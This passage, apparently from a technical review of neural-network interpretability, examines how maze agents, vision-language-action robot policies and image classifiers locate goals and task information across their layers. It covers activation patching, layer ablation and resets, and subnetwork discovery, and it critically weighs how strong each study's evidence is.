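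Changing the weights worked better. The researcher trained the agent further on a single goal, such as hunting cows, then copied a small part of the altered weights back into the original agent. Copying between 500 and 50,000 weights was enough for the original agent to match the retrained one on that goal. The researcher interprets each set of weights as a reflex tied to one goal and sees no sign of a general mechanism for pursuing any target. The extra training may have created these compact sets, though, so they are only weak evidence of how the original agent stored its goals. Still, they show that changing a small part of a network's weights can switch it to a goal even when its activations reveal nothing about that goal beyond what is visible on the screen.

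In language models that act as agents, the order of sub-tasks can also appear over time. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, move through mazes written out as text. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal in every run. When they removed the door, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, so the key's usefulness doesn't fully explain why the model picked it up.

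Their probes recovered a rough map of the maze, including the positions of the agent and goal, and the next several moves. The model's activations held more about the layout and moves further ahead before it wrote out its reasoning, and more about the next move afterwards. This resembles the change from target to direction in the Heist agent, but here it happens between two points in the text as well as between early and late layers.

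Arghal and colleagues also overwrote activations. Replacing them in all layers at once always changed the agent's action, while replacing them in a single layer gave little control over it. They concluded that the state of the task is distributed across layers. The first result is unsurprising, since the action depends on little else once every layer is replaced. The second result is better evidence for their conclusion, although other layers might have restored what the researchers changed.

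## Where robot policies turn an instruction into a movement

A robot that follows written instructions has to identify the requested object, find it in the camera image and move an arm to it. Probes on the maze agents suggested a similar order, since they could read the target before the direction. In many recent robot policies, one module processes the image and the instruction and another generates the movement, so researchers can test the layers of each module and the connections between the modules separately.

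### A backbone and an action expert

A vision-language-action model starts as a vision-language model, a transformer trained on large collections of images and text. Developers then train it further on recordings of robots at work. The pretrained part is called the backbone, and its tokens are image patches and the words of the instruction.

In some of these models, such as OpenVLA, the backbone generates the movement one token at a time. Many newer models have a separate action expert, a smaller network that turns random numbers into a short series of movement commands over several passes (ten in MolmoBot). On each pass, the expert uses attention to draw information from the backbone. It is connected to all 18 backbone layers in Physical Intelligence's π0.5 and to all 36 in MolmoBot and MolmoAct2.

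This design allows two kinds of patching. A researcher can overwrite activations inside the backbone and let all the later layers recompute, which tests what those activations contribute by any route. Or they can leave the backbone unchanged and overwrite only what the expert receives from one layer, such as layer 24. Residual connections carry a change inside the backbone to every later layer, so only the second method shows which layers the expert uses.

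### An apple and a banana

*Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (October 2026) applied both methods to π0.5, MolmoAct2 and MolmoBot. The researchers recorded 13 pairs of household objects on a table, each pair in two arrangements with left and right swapped.

Suppose an apple lies on the left and a banana on the right, and the instruction is to pick up the apple. The model needs to know the layout of the scene and the requested object, which together determine the target location. The researchers copied activations from donor runs in which the layout, the request or both were different. Where the arm should then go depends on what the copied activations contain:

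| Donor run | If they contain the layout | If they contain the requested object | If they contain the target location |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: other layout, other request | right | right | left |
| B: same layout, other request | left | right | right |
| C: other layout, same request | right | left | right |

In comparison A, the donor run has the banana on the left and asks for the banana, so its target is on the left. Copying the request makes the arm reach for the banana, which is on the right in the original scene. Copying the target location changes nothing. In each comparison, two of the three kinds of information would send the arm to the right, so the researchers needed all three comparisons to tell the kinds apart.

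They calculated the path of the robot's hand from the predicted commands. If τₒ is the original path, τₚ the path after patching, and τᵣ the path when the unpatched model is asked for the other object in the original scene, the normalised trajectory shift is

E = (τₚ − τₒ) · (τᵣ − τₒ) / ‖τᵣ − τₒ‖²

Each path is a list of coordinates. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products, and the denominator is the sum of the squared differences. For an example using only the final position, suppose the other object lies 20 cm to the right and a patch moves the hand 10 cm to the right and 5 cm forward. Then E = (10 × 20 + 5 × 0) / 20² = 0.5. A value of 0 means no shift towards the other object, and 1 means the full distance. Because E doesn't include the 5 cm forward movement, the researchers also measured displacement in every direction, and the same layers stood out.

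They first patched the connections to the action expert, one at a time and then three neighbouring ones together. Averaged over comparisons B and C, the largest shifts were:

| Model | Best single connection | Best three neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| MolmoBot | over 0.50 | close to 0.70 |
| π0.5 | over 0.35 | over 0.70 |
| MolmoAct2 | nearly 0.30 | over 0.40 |

Most of the other connections had little effect individually. In comparison A, E was within 0.022 of zero for every patch, as we would expect if the expert receives the target location.

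Replacing the layout and the request together in comparison A leaves the target on the left, so the expert could also have received them separately and combined them itself. To test this, the researchers patched the image tokens, the noun or all the text at the same layers of the backbone. If the layout or the request had still been available separately at those layers, one of these patches should have moved the arm in comparison A. But E stayed within 0.05 of zero, compared with 0.42 to 0.88 in the other comparisons.

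The researchers conclude that a band of one to three layers accounts for most of the backbone's influence on the movement. This fits MolmoBot and π0.5 better than MolmoAct2, where patching the strongest three connections produced less than half of the full shift. When they patched everything except the strongest one or three connections, the arm still moved appreciably towards the other object, so layers outside the band also influence the movement.

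Patching inside the backbone showed how the target location gets there. In the early layers, copying the image tokens from one camera moved the arm almost all the way to the other object whenever the layouts differed. This is unsurprising, since it is nearly the same as swapping the photograph. Copying the noun token in these layers changed which object the arm moved toward.

Deeper in the backbone, these effects weakened and the text tokens began to carry the target location. Comparison C shows this most clearly because both runs have the same instruction. Copying text tokens from the later layers still redirected the arm, so by then those tokens must have contained information from the picture. At layer 18 of MolmoAct2, patching just four tokens retained 89% of the effect of patching all the text. These were the noun, the full stop after the task, the word "The" that follows it and a later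 "the".

The evidence for successive stages is strong because it comes from redirecting the robot as well as from probes. Requests for the apple and the banana pass through the same stages, as the keys did in the maze agent. The stages also depend on the model's design. In MolmoBot and MolmoAct2, the image tokens come before the instruction and cannot attend to it, so they never contain information about it. In π0.5, the image tokens can attend to the instruction, and in the middle layers they carry the target location too.

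### Keeping three connections out of 36

If the expert mainly uses a few connections, the others may be unnecessary. The researchers trained versions of MolmoBot with most connections missing, some with the full training recipe and some by adapting the released model for another 50,000 steps. They tested each version on the same 3,000 simulated episodes, in which the robot had to pick up an object, place it at a target or put it next to another object:

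| Layers connected | Training | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| All 36 | released model | 46.9% |
| 23–25 | full recipe | 46.7% |
| 24 | full recipe | 45.6% |
| 23–25 | adapted | 45.1% |
| 24 | adapted | 44.5% |
| 12 | adapted | 17.8% |

Keeping only 3 of the 36 connections made almost no difference to success. It also let the backbone stop after layer 25, which cut the time needed to produce a series of movements from 311 to 209 milliseconds.

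The layer-12 policy shows that the choice of layer matters, but its 17.8% should be compared with the 44.5% of the adapted layer-24 policy. Even that comparison is biased towards layer 24, because both policies started from the released model, whose expert already relied heavily on that layer. The layer-12 policy also can't use anything that the 23 later backbone layers compute, so it may have failed because it had too little processing to draw on. Testing a policy connected only to layer 30 would have helped to separate these explanations.

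The success of the restricted policies is also limited evidence about the original policy, because a network trained with three connections learns to pass everything it needs through them, whether or not the original did. It is better evidence that knowing the computation's location helped in redesigning the policy, which researchers can't usually assume.

For π0.5, the researchers limited the expert to layers 14 to 16 and tested the policy on a real robot arm. It succeeded in 67 of 100 trials, against 64 for the version with all 18 connections, a difference well within chance. Successful trials were about a quarter shorter, with median times averaging 26.5 seconds across seven tasks, down from 34.9. Faster computation can't explain this, because the restriction saved only about 5% of the arithmetic. The restricted policy did worse on some tasks and better on others. It put a marker in a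 mug in 10 of 20 trials, compared with 15 for the original, but put a mug in a bin in 8 of 10, compared with 3.

The researchers patched only at the first moment of an episode, when both objects were visible and the robot was always in the same state. The band might be different while the robot is grasping or releasing an object. The experiments also used only 13 object pairs and two locations. The researchers don't claim that the layers and tokens they identified are the only ones that store the information.

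They argue that the restricted policies partly make up for this, because they completed whole tasks, including grasping and stacking. If later phases needed very different connections, success should have fallen. But these policies were all trained with the restriction in place, so they could have learned to grasp using whatever the remaining layers supplied. Patching the original models during a grasp would be a more direct test.

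### When the loss of any layer stops the robot

Results can look very different when parts are removed without retraining. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) set single layers to zero in several models and tested them mainly on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with four sets of household tasks. X-VLA, which has 24 layers, normally succeeded in 88% to 99% of episodes, depending on the task set, but it failed every episode when any one layer was set to zero. Removing any one of the 16 layers in the action module of Nvidia's GR00T N1.5 had the same effect on the three task sets with usable results.

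SmolVLA, a much smaller model, was more robust. Zeroing one layer of its action expert reduced average success from 74.8% to 71.0% on one set of tasks, and from 41.2% to 19.2% on the set with the longest tasks. These figures are averages over all the layers, so they could mask a single indispensable one. If zeroing one of the 32 layers reduced success to zero and zeroing any other had no effect, the average on the first set would still be 72.5%.

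If the loss of any layer of X-VLA stops every task, the result gives no reason to assign a particular task to a particular layer. It also doesn't show that every layer holds an essential skill. A layer might control grasping or merely pass on the camera image, and zeroing a layer may itself have disrupted the later ones.

Success rates exaggerate the damage further, because a robot acts many times in an episode. If a task required 100 correct steps and a damaged policy got each one right 95% of the time, it would complete the task in only 0.6% of attempts. A policy can therefore score 0% and still have most of its abilities.

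A single success rate for the whole task can't reveal a double dissociation between grasping and placing. To look for one, researchers could test placing by starting with the object already in the gripper, and test grasping without requiring the robot to place anything.

### Replaying another task's movement

Grant and colleagues also recorded π0.5's activations as it completed one task, then had it attempt a second task in a different scene while they overwrote two layers of its action expert with the recorded activations at every step. Excluding near ties, the resulting commands were closer to those normally given for the first task than to those for the second 99.6% of the time. The robot completed the second task in only 2.6% of cases.

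The effect was weaker in other models. The recorded task prevailed 52.1% of the time in SmolVLA and 57.0% in GR00T N1.5. The GR00T N1.5 figure fell to 6.7% when the comparison used the velocity of the robot's hand. X-VLA scored 99.8%, but that excludes the 60% of its steps that were near ties.

Grant and colleagues repeated the experiment with π0.5 on a real arm, using one task with coloured blocks and another in which the arm puts a soft toy in a bowl. The arm carried out the recorded task in 26 of 26 trials in one direction and 18 of 26 in the other. Random patches of the same size produced the recorded task in 1 of 48 trials. When the researchers moved the object 10 to 15 cm from its recorded position, the arm still went to the old position in all 50 trials. They conclude that the activations contain a movement tied to fixed coordinates, not a general idea of the task.

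However, the patch overwrote the last two of the expert's 18 layers at all 50 positions from which the expert produces its commands. Little remains after these layers that could change the movement, so overwriting them is close to replaying the recorded commands, which would also send the arm to the old position. The experiment shows that the end of the expert contains a specific movement, as some part of any policy must, but it doesn't show how the network computed that movement.

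*Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found a similar contrast between models. The researchers ran three models on an instruction and a paraphrase of it, then copied one layer's activations from the original run into the paraphrased run. In VLA-Adapter, copying the final block recovered 96.8% of the difference in the action, but that block comes directly before the action. In the other two models, the best single layer recovered only 10.5% and 31.3%. The researchers take this to mean that those models process the task across many layers. They may be right, but copying a few neighbouring layers together might have recovered much more. In π0.5, patching three connections instead of one doubled the shift in the apple-and-banana comparisons.

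Grant and colleagues also propose that the backbone selects the goal and the action expert generates the movement. In SmolVLA, copying activations from a recorded task into the expert made that task prevail 78.6% of the time, compared with 25.6% for the backbone. In failed runs, patching the expert sent the arm to the wrong place, while patching the backbone usually left the robot stalled until time ran out. The expert is closer to the output, so some of this difference would be expected in any model.

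That objection applies less to the evidence that the backbone selects the goal. Grant and colleagues gave the models no instruction, then edited the backbone's activations at the positions where the instruction would have been. This restored correct goal selection in four of the five models, while random edits and edits taken from the wrong task did not. The exception, OpenVLA-OFT, has no separate backbone pathway.

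Probes partly support the proposed division between the backbone and the expert, but the evidence for each half comes from a different model. In π0.5, a probe identified the goal with 76.4% accuracy from the backbone and 62.6% from the expert. In SmolVLA, probes could read the physical state of the scene more easily from the expert than from the backbone.

The apple-and-banana comparisons show that in three models the backbone has already combined the request with the scene by the time the expert draws on it, so the work does not divide simply into a backbone that identifies what to fetch and an expert that locates it. The expert still has to turn the target location into a path for the arm, and this is the part of the division that both studies best support.

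### Different routes for the instruction

Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-Trace*, tested the routes by which images and words influence the movement. They blocked attention from the positions that generate the action to the image tokens or the text tokens. When they did this in every layer, average success on LIBERO changed as follows:

| Model | Intact | No attention to images | No attention to text |
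|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 96.9% | 1.0% | 83.1% |
| OpenVLA | 70.5% | 23.4% | 0.0% |

Shi and colleagues then narrowed the block to particular layers, using LIBERO's longest tasks. In π0.5, blocking the images at the most vulnerable layer cut success from 93.5% to 4.0%, while blocking the text at any layer made little difference. They describe this as a narrow visual bottleneck. In OpenVLA, success fell to zero at several layers, which suggests that the information it needs passes through a broader range of layers.

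π0.5's action expert can do without the text tokens because the image tokens already contain what the instruction contributed. The image tokens can attend to the text tokens before the action expert uses either. When Shi and colleagues blocked attention between image and text tokens at that earlier stage, average success fell to 40.0%, and success on the longest tasks fell to zero. This result fits the finding that π0.5's image tokens come to carry the target location.

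A layer that carries the instruction could look unimportant if researchers test it only on scenes that suggest a single obvious action. When Grant and colleagues gave π0.5 an empty instruction, it still succeeded in 31.6% of episodes on a set of tasks where the scene often reveals what to do, but in 5.8% on a set with more ambiguous scenes. With the proper instruction, it succeeded in more than 90% on both sets.

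Shi and colleagues point out that blocking attention tests only whether a route is necessary. A vulnerable layer may be where the expert picks up the target location, or simply the image. Copying activations between scenes can distinguish these possibilities, as it did for the band of layers in π0.5.

Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, looked for the effect of language inside the action module. They altered instructions by substituting a synonym or a more general word, reversing a direction such as "left", naming an object that wasn't there, or deleting the text. They then restored one layer's activations to their values from the run with the original instruction and measured how much this changed the error in the predicted movement.

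In GR00T N1.7, the effects were concentrated in the early layers and rose and fell at regular intervals. These intervals match the design, in which only every fourth layer of the action module can attend to the words. In π0.5, the effects were spread over the earliest layers and some later ones. Reversing a direction had particularly strong effects in both models.

The early layers of π0.5's expert don't stand out in the apple-and-banana comparisons, where the strongest connections were at layers 14 to 16. However, E measures only a shift towards another object at the start of an episode, whereas Wulff and Cangelosi counted any change in the movement's error, at moments sampled from whole episodes. There is therefore good evidence that π0.5's expert picks up which of two locations to reach for in the narrow band, but we can't assume that all the effects of an instruction pass through it.

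Wulff and Cangelosi's map of π0.5 is also less reliable than their map of GR00T. Patching every layer takes a long time, so they first estimated the effects from gradients, which predict how a very small change in an activation would alter the output. In GR00T, these estimates agreed closely with actual patching (correlation 0.95). In π0.5, the estimates were almost unrelated to the patching results (0.09), and for reversed directions they sometimes had the wrong sign. The researchers patched only some layers to check. They also scored every movement against the original demonstration, so the results show that an altered instruction changed the movement, but not whether the robot followed the new instruction correctly.

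### Reading progress and following attention

A probe can also estimate how far a robot has got through a task. In *Progress Probes P²*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on π0.5's backbone, using only successful runs, to predict the share of time remaining. This share is 1 − t/T, where t is the current step and T is the length of the run, so at step 30 of a 120-step run it is 0.75. The probe explained 83% of the variation in the share. A probe on PaliGemma, the vision-language model underlying π0.5, explained 69%. Much of the signal is therefore available from images of the scene without any training on robot actions.

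The probe is useful for detecting failures. When a robot drops an object or gets stuck, the probe's estimate of progress falls behind the usual schedule. In simulation, a failed run received a higher warning score than a successful one about 91% of the time. The lag also suggests that the probe isn't just tracking elapsed time, which would keep increasing during a failure. But Bhardwaj and colleagues did not alter the signal to see whether the robot's behaviour changed, so their results don't show that π0.5 uses a measure of progress to decide when to move from one sub-goal to the next. They also did not compare layers.

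Another way to follow a task through a network is to measure attention shares. For each position that generates the action, attention assigns the available tokens weights that add up to 1. A source's share is the sum of the weights on its tokens. Shi and colleagues found that π0.5's attention shifted from the stove to the moka pot as the robot went from turning on the stove to putting the pot on it.

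*EWAM* (2026) uses attention shares to argue that a 30-layer robot policy works in three stages, which the researchers describe as understanding the task, imagining what will happen, and forming an action. The policy, developed by Yinwang Intelligent Technology, combines a vision-language module, a module that predicts future video frames, and an action module. In layers 0 to 9, the action module gives 75.4% of its attention to vision-language tokens. In layers 10 to 19, the share going to video rises to 24.3%, and in the last ten layers 59.5% goes to the action module's own tokens.

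They also blocked some of these sources in the finished model, without retraining it. Intact, it succeeded in 92.8% of episodes:

| Source blocked | Layers | Share of attention | Success when blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision-language | 0–9 | 75.4% | 76.5% |
| Video | 0–9 | 14.1% | 92.0% |
| Video | 10–19 | 24.3% | 0.25% |
| Video | 20–29 | 15.3% | 65.8% |

The shares are a poor guide to what the policy depends on. Video received almost the same share in the first ten layers as in the last ten, but blocking it lowered success by less than one point in the first ten and by 27 points in the last ten. Blocking the source with by far the largest share lowered success by only 16 points, yet blocking just the predicted future frames in the middle layers reduced it to 3.55%.

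An attention share shows where information could have come from, so it is weaker evidence than blocking the source or replacing its contents. Attention multiplies each token's weight by its value, so a weight of 0.8 on a value of 0.1 contributes 0.08, while a weight of 0.2 on a value of 2 contributes 0.4. Later layers may also not use what attention has brought in, or may get the same information by another route. And because the weights must add up to 1, tokens receive attention even when none of them is useful.

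*EWAM* also kept the future frames in place but changed their content, to check that the policy hadn't failed only because an input was missing. For each of five tasks, it took the middle-layer activations for the future frames from one successful run and inserted them at the start of five other runs of the same task. All 25 runs had succeeded without the change, but only 4 succeeded with it.

In one task, the robot had to adjust a bottle, using its right arm if the opening faced left and its left arm if the opening faced right. The donor run used the right arm, and all five altered runs started with that arm too. In the two runs where the right arm was correct, it first reached for the wrong place but recovered once the researchers stopped inserting activations. The other three runs required the left arm, and all of them failed. The predicted frames in the middle layers therefore influence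 both which arm the robot uses and where it reaches.

The finished model depends almost completely on its action module's access to video in layers 10 to 19, but a policy can evidently learn to do the task nearly as well without it. When the researchers trained versions from scratch, without robot pretraining, the full design succeeded in 83% of episodes, and a version that never had this access succeeded in 78%.

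## Which image-classifier findings hold for control policies

Running the same test on image classifiers and control policies is safer than assuming that findings about one apply to the other. Researchers have tested classifiers far more often than policies, and Meyes and colleagues cited classifier research in 2020 to support their results on swinging up a pole. Resetting a trained layer to its initial weights is a good candidate for a shared test, because there are published results for both kinds of network.

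### Resetting a trained layer

A network starts with random weights in every layer. Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019), in *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, saved these starting weights, trained the network, and then put them back into one layer at a time. For the second layer of a four-layer network, the weights are then

layer 1 trained, layer 2 initial, layer 3 trained, layer 4 trained

*Are All Layers Created Equal?* (2019) reset individual layers of trained networks and measured the error without further training. It called a layer "critical" if resetting it greatly increased the error, and "ambient" if resetting it made almost no difference. The 2022 journal version renamed ambient layers "robust". Some researchers also reset layers during training, but the network then relearns them. According to *Reset It and Forget It* (2023), this can help reinforcement learning.

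Zhang, Bengio and Singer first tested a small digit classifier with three layers of 256 units and an output layer. Its first layer was critical, and the others were robust. When they filled any one layer with new random weights instead, accuracy fell to the level of guessing.

The old random weights work better than new ones because the other layers were trained alongside them. Suppose a unit initially doubles its input, training changes the factor to 2.1, and the next layer halves the result, so the output is 1.05 times the input. Resetting the first factor to 2 gives 1.0, which is nearly the same, but a new random factor of −1.5 gives −0.75, which has the wrong sign. This can't be the whole explanation, because the distance a layer's weights had moved during training did not predict whether the layer was robust.

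A layer that is robust to being reset may still be necessary, because resetting it removes only what it learned, whereas ablation removes its output entirely.

Resetting a layer after the first did less harm, on average, in wider networks. This trend was weaker for small colour photographs, which are harder to classify than digits. Zhang and colleagues concluded that a large network with an easy task needs to train only a few of its layers.

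In VGG networks, which have no residual connections, the early layers were again critical and the late ones robust. In residual networks, the critical layers were spread over the whole depth. These networks process an image in several stages, each at a lower resolution than the last, and each stage behaved somewhat like a small network. Many more blocks were critical when the task was to distinguish ImageNet's 1,000 classes, especially in smaller networks.

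Giving robust residual blocks new random weights also did little harm, probably because the residual connection carries most of the signal past the blocks. *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025) suggests that such weights also cause little disturbance because they are usually small and centred on zero. Its experiments give new random weights to one feed-forward part at a time in a vision transformer and GPT-2.

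Zhang and colleagues also trained residual networks in which most blocks kept their initial weights. On ImageNet, a 152-layer network of this kind had an error of 35.8%, compared with 31.7% for the fully trained network and 41.5% for one trained without those blocks, so the untrained blocks were evidently useful. In a 50-layer network, though, leaving the blocks untrained gave a higher error than omitting them (44.4% against 41.5%).

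Resetting all the robust layers at once seriously harmed performance, at least in the digit classifiers and the deeper residual networks. Resetting alternate layers often worked much better. A network that can do without the training of any one robust layer therefore cannot necessarily do without the training of all of them.

These experiments measured overall error, so they don't show whether a critical layer matters to every class or only to some. *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (2023) replaced single layers with earlier versions and scored memorised examples separately from ordinary ones. It found that memorisation was distributed across layers, and that similar layers were critical for memorised and ordinary examples. Researchers could score classes separately in the same way.

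### The same test on robot arms

In *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation*, Dai, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2019) applied the reset to policies for two simulated robot arms. Each arm had to reach a red ball. The task was harder for the Jaco arm because the ball could be anywhere in a three-dimensional region, while for the Fetch arm it was always on a table.

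Half the agents trained with domain randomisation, in which the colours and textures of everything except the ball kept changing. This is meant to prepare a policy for the varied appearance of the real world. Half the agents received readings from the arm's joints. Combining these options gave eight kinds of agent, and Dai and colleagues trained five copies of each. They used the best copy of each for the resets and the ablation of single filters.

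All the agents had the same five layers. Two convolutional layers process the camera image, a fully connected layer combines the results with any joint readings, a recurrent layer keeps a memory from one step to the next, and an output layer chooses the movement. The results were:

| Layer | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First convolutional | One filter switched off at a time | Little effect in Fetch agents, but a few filters mattered greatly in Jaco agents |
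| Second convolutional | One filter switched off at a time | Little effect in Fetch agents, and less variation between filters than in the first layer |
| Fully connected | Reset | Every agent needed at least the first round of training |
| Recurrent | Reset | Nearly all agents still worked with the initial weights |
| Output | Reset | Fetch agents still worked with the initial weights |

Dai and colleagues describe the resets as mostly in line with the classifier results, because the later layers became robust after a few rounds of training. An arm can work with a random output layer because the earlier layers can learn to produce activations that those random weights turn into the right movement.

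Difficulty also seems to have a similar effect. Agents trained with changing visuals needed their later training more, and one kind of Jaco agent trained with changing visuals and no joint readings needed all its layers. However, Dai and colleagues tested that agent on the simulator's plain visuals, where even its best copy missed about 20% of the targets, so part of its sensitivity may come from the unfamiliar images.

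The recurrent layer is the best illustration of what a reset can miss. Dai and colleagues also fixed its memory at average values, so that it could no longer carry information from one step to the next. The percentages of targets reached were:

| Arm and inputs | Plain training, normal memory | Plain training, fixed memory | Randomised training, normal memory | Randomised training, fixed memory |
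|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch, camera only | 100.0 | 98.8 | 98.3 | 65.8 |
| Fetch, camera and joints | 100.0 | 99.0 | 99.7 | 83.8 |
| Jaco, camera only | 99.5 | 91.9 | 65.0 | 42.2 |
| Jaco, camera and joints | 99.5 | 94.3 | 99.1 | 74.6 |

Agents trained with changing visuals relied heavily on memory, but most did not need trained weights in the recurrent layer that provides it. Random recurrent connections apparently preserve enough information about earlier observations for the output layer to use. Someone who only reset the layer's weights might have wrongly concluded that these agents don't need memory.

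Dai and colleagues found no sign that changing visuals made the agents more redundant, and so less affected by losing one filter, although they had also expected this. They could not judge a filter's importance from an image generated to activate it as strongly as possible. For one filter, this image was almost black, as if the filter did nothing, yet removing that filter reduced success from 81% to 72%.

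The arms have only one goal per episode, so the resets don't show where a policy handles successive goals. But researchers could group episodes by target, much as they can group test photographs by label, and check whether resetting a layer harms performance more for, say, targets on the left than for those on the right.

### What the cited classifier studies found

Meyes and colleagues cited three studies to support the claim that image classifiers represent specific classes locally. None of these studies tests whether damaging a particular layer affects a particular class.

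The first, by Veit and colleagues, mainly supports redundancy. Removing a single block usually did little harm to the residual networks' accuracy, and accuracy fell only gradually when the researchers shuffled the blocks.

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) presents ways to display what happens inside GoogLeNet, an image classifier. Early layers respond to edges and later ones to shapes and parts of objects, including several detectors for ears of differing floppiness. This pattern is closer to the view of successive stages than to localisation by class. The article estimates how much a channel contributes to an answer such as "Labrador retriever" by multiplying the channel's activation by the rate at which the answer's score rises with that activation. It includes no ablations, describes its interfaces as speculative, and uses GoogLeNet because that network's neurons seemed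 unusually meaningful.

The third study comes closest to the claim. Rafegas, Vanrell and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Trained CNNs by Indexing Neuron Selectivity*, collected the 100 image patches that most strongly activated each unit of a classifier with five convolutional layers. They counted the classes among these patches and calculated

class selectivity = (100 − number of classes) / 99

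A unit scores 1 for class selectivity if all its patches come from one class, and about 0.61 if they come from 40 classes. No units in the first layers were selective for a class. About 5% were quite selective in the third layer, and more than half scored above 0.6 in the fifth. The share of units selective for colour fell from 40% in the first layer to around 20% in the deeper ones.

Rafegas and colleagues' result is evidence that units selective for a class tend to be in the later layers. It would be analogous to the control result only if different classes depended on different layers, which they did not report. They also measured only activity, not the effect of removing any part of the network, and they described the link between high selectivity and localised representation as speculation.

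The group's own VGG-19 experiments would have been better support, since they measured the loss of individual classes after damage to individual layers. The 2020 paper cites those experiments, but for a different point.

### Why sub-goals are harder to score than classes

A digit classifier has a separate accuracy for each digit, whereas a policy's return covers a whole episode. If a task has three sub-goals, the chance of completing it is

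p₁ × p₂ × p₃

where p₂ is the chance of reaching the second sub-goal after the first, and p₃ the chance of reaching the third after the second. With 0.95 for each, the policy completes the task in about 86% of episodes. If an ablation lowers p₁ to 0.2, completion falls to 18%, and it falls to the same 18% if the ablation lowers p₃ instead. The overall score can't distinguish the two.

Recording each sub-goal separately solves only part of the problem. If the damaged policy never reaches the first sub-goal, its performance on the other two can't be measured. If it reaches the first in only a few episodes, those probably had easy starting positions, so the later skills may look better than they are.

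A policy's errors also change its later inputs. If a damaged pole-balancing policy lets the pole tip slightly too far, it must then correct a steeper tilt, perhaps one that was rare in training. The final failure therefore reflects both the original damage and the policy's response to an unfamiliar situation. This probably helps explain why zeroing any one layer of X-VLA caused every task to fail, whereas residual image classifiers usually still work after losing a block.

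To separate these effects, a researcher could record an intact agent's observations, feed them to the damaged network, and compare the actions. The damaged network's errors would then not affect its next input. *Ablation of a Robot's Brain* used a similar approach in 2018 on a network that steered a loop along a wire. It tested the damaged network on 24 fixed pictures, eight from each of three categories, without letting it move the robot.

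In that respect the experiment resembled a classifier test. Each removal shifted the steering the same way for every picture, so there was little sign that groups of units specialised in particular pictures. The division into six types of group was also weak, with an average silhouette score of 0.309, where compact, well-separated clusters score near 1 and overlapping ones near 0. The study therefore reports clearer localisation of function than its evidence supports.

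However, fixed observations don't show whether the robot could recover from an error. A small steering error may be harmless if the next picture leads the network to correct it. A full test therefore needs both recorded observations and real episodes.

### Testing one phase at a time

A better experiment on the pole-swinging agent of 2020 would damage it in one phase only, instead of for the whole episode. This would show whether a failure to balance comes from the balancing itself or from a faulty swing-up. Before starting, the researcher has to define the boundary between the phases, for example as the first moment when the pole is within 10 degrees of vertical. The intact agent then runs many times, and the simulator saves the positions and speeds of the cart and pole at that moment. These saved states serve as starting points for the balancing trials:

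| Phase tested | Start | When the units are off | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swing-up | Pole hanging down | Until the pole comes within 10 degrees of vertical | Whether it gets there, and whether the restored network can then balance it |
| Balancing | Saved state with the pole nearly upright | For the whole trial | Whether the pole stays up |

If removing half of a layer's units lowers both scores equally, the layer contributes to both swing-up and balancing. If the pole comes up in the first test but the restored network can't balance it, the damaged network must have left the pole in a bad state for balancing.

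The phases should also be equally long. Suppose ablating a layer gives the agent a 0.1% chance of failing at each step. The agent would survive a 100-step phase 90% of the time, but a 900-step phase only 41% of the time. The layer would look far more important for the longer phase, although the damage per step was the same.

The 2020 agent had no memory, so a researcher could switch its units off and on without lasting effect on the network. A recurrent policy like those of Dai and colleagues does have memory, which the researcher must save along with the physical state. Otherwise the agent would start balancing with no record of the swing-up. If an ablation ends partway through an episode, its effects may also persist in the memory.

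States saved from an intact agent are probably easier to handle than those a damaged agent would reach by itself, so some balancing trials should start with the pole moving faster or tilted further.

This design needs no new training. Merel and colleagues used part of it with their virtual rat, holding units at their average values only between the first and second touch of the ball.

### Shared weights in an underwater vehicle

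More recent work has looked for separate tasks among a policy's individual weights instead of its layers. *Task-specific Subnetwork Discovery in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Underwater Navigation* (Liu, Laux and colleagues, 2026) studies a network that steers a simulated underwater vehicle to a crab, a shell or an octopus. The network estimates the future reward of each possible action. It has one context input per animal, set to 1 for the animal it should find and 0 for the others.

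For each task, they looked for a smaller set of weights that could reproduce the full network's estimates. They multiplied every weight by a mask value of 1 (keep) or 0 (remove), and trained the masks to minimise

average of (full estimate − masked estimate)² + λ × (sum of the keep probabilities)

The second term rewards removing weights, and λ sets how strongly. The original weights stayed fixed.

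About a third of the weights were not needed for any task. Of the rest, 98.2% were in every task's subnetwork and 1.45% were in just one. About 85% of these task-specific weights connected the context inputs to the first hidden layer. In a simpler grid world, where an agent collects objects of a requested colour, the figures were similar (96.8%, 1.6% and 81%).

Liu and colleagues conclude that the tasks share most of the network, which uses the context inputs to tell them apart. The sharing agrees with results from the key-collecting maze agent, which used the same channels for different keys. But the network kept most of its weights, and a weight that survives mild pressure to remove it isn't necessarily important. The amount of sharing might look quite different with a larger λ.

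The 85% also results largely from how the network receives its instructions. During the search for a crab, the context input for the shell task is 0, so a weight of 5 on that input contributes 5 × 0 = 0. The mask can remove this weight without affecting the crab search, so the weight almost automatically counts as specific to the shell task. Only about 0.2% of the weights in use were task-specific and not attached to a context input.

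The masks separated the tasks better in the grid world, where most subnetworks earned their highest returns on their own task. In the underwater simulation, the full network had learned a rather poor policy that performed about equally on all tasks. Restricting it to one task's subnetwork did not markedly reduce performance on the others, so the evidence that these subnetworks are specialised is weak. Liu and colleagues suggest next removing context connections at random from the full network, which would test whether the vehicle's policy depends on them to distinguish tasks.

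These are alternative tasks, and the vehicle does only one of them in an episode. The study therefore doesn't show whether a policy keeps successive sub-goals in separate weights. The evidence so far on whether classifier findings carry over is as follows:

| Finding in image classifiers | Evidence from control policies | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Later layers often work with their initial weights | Dai and colleagues found this in most of their robot-arm agents | Holds |
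| Harder tasks make more layers critical | One kind of Jaco agent needed all its layers, but it was tested on unfamiliar visuals | Tentatively holds |
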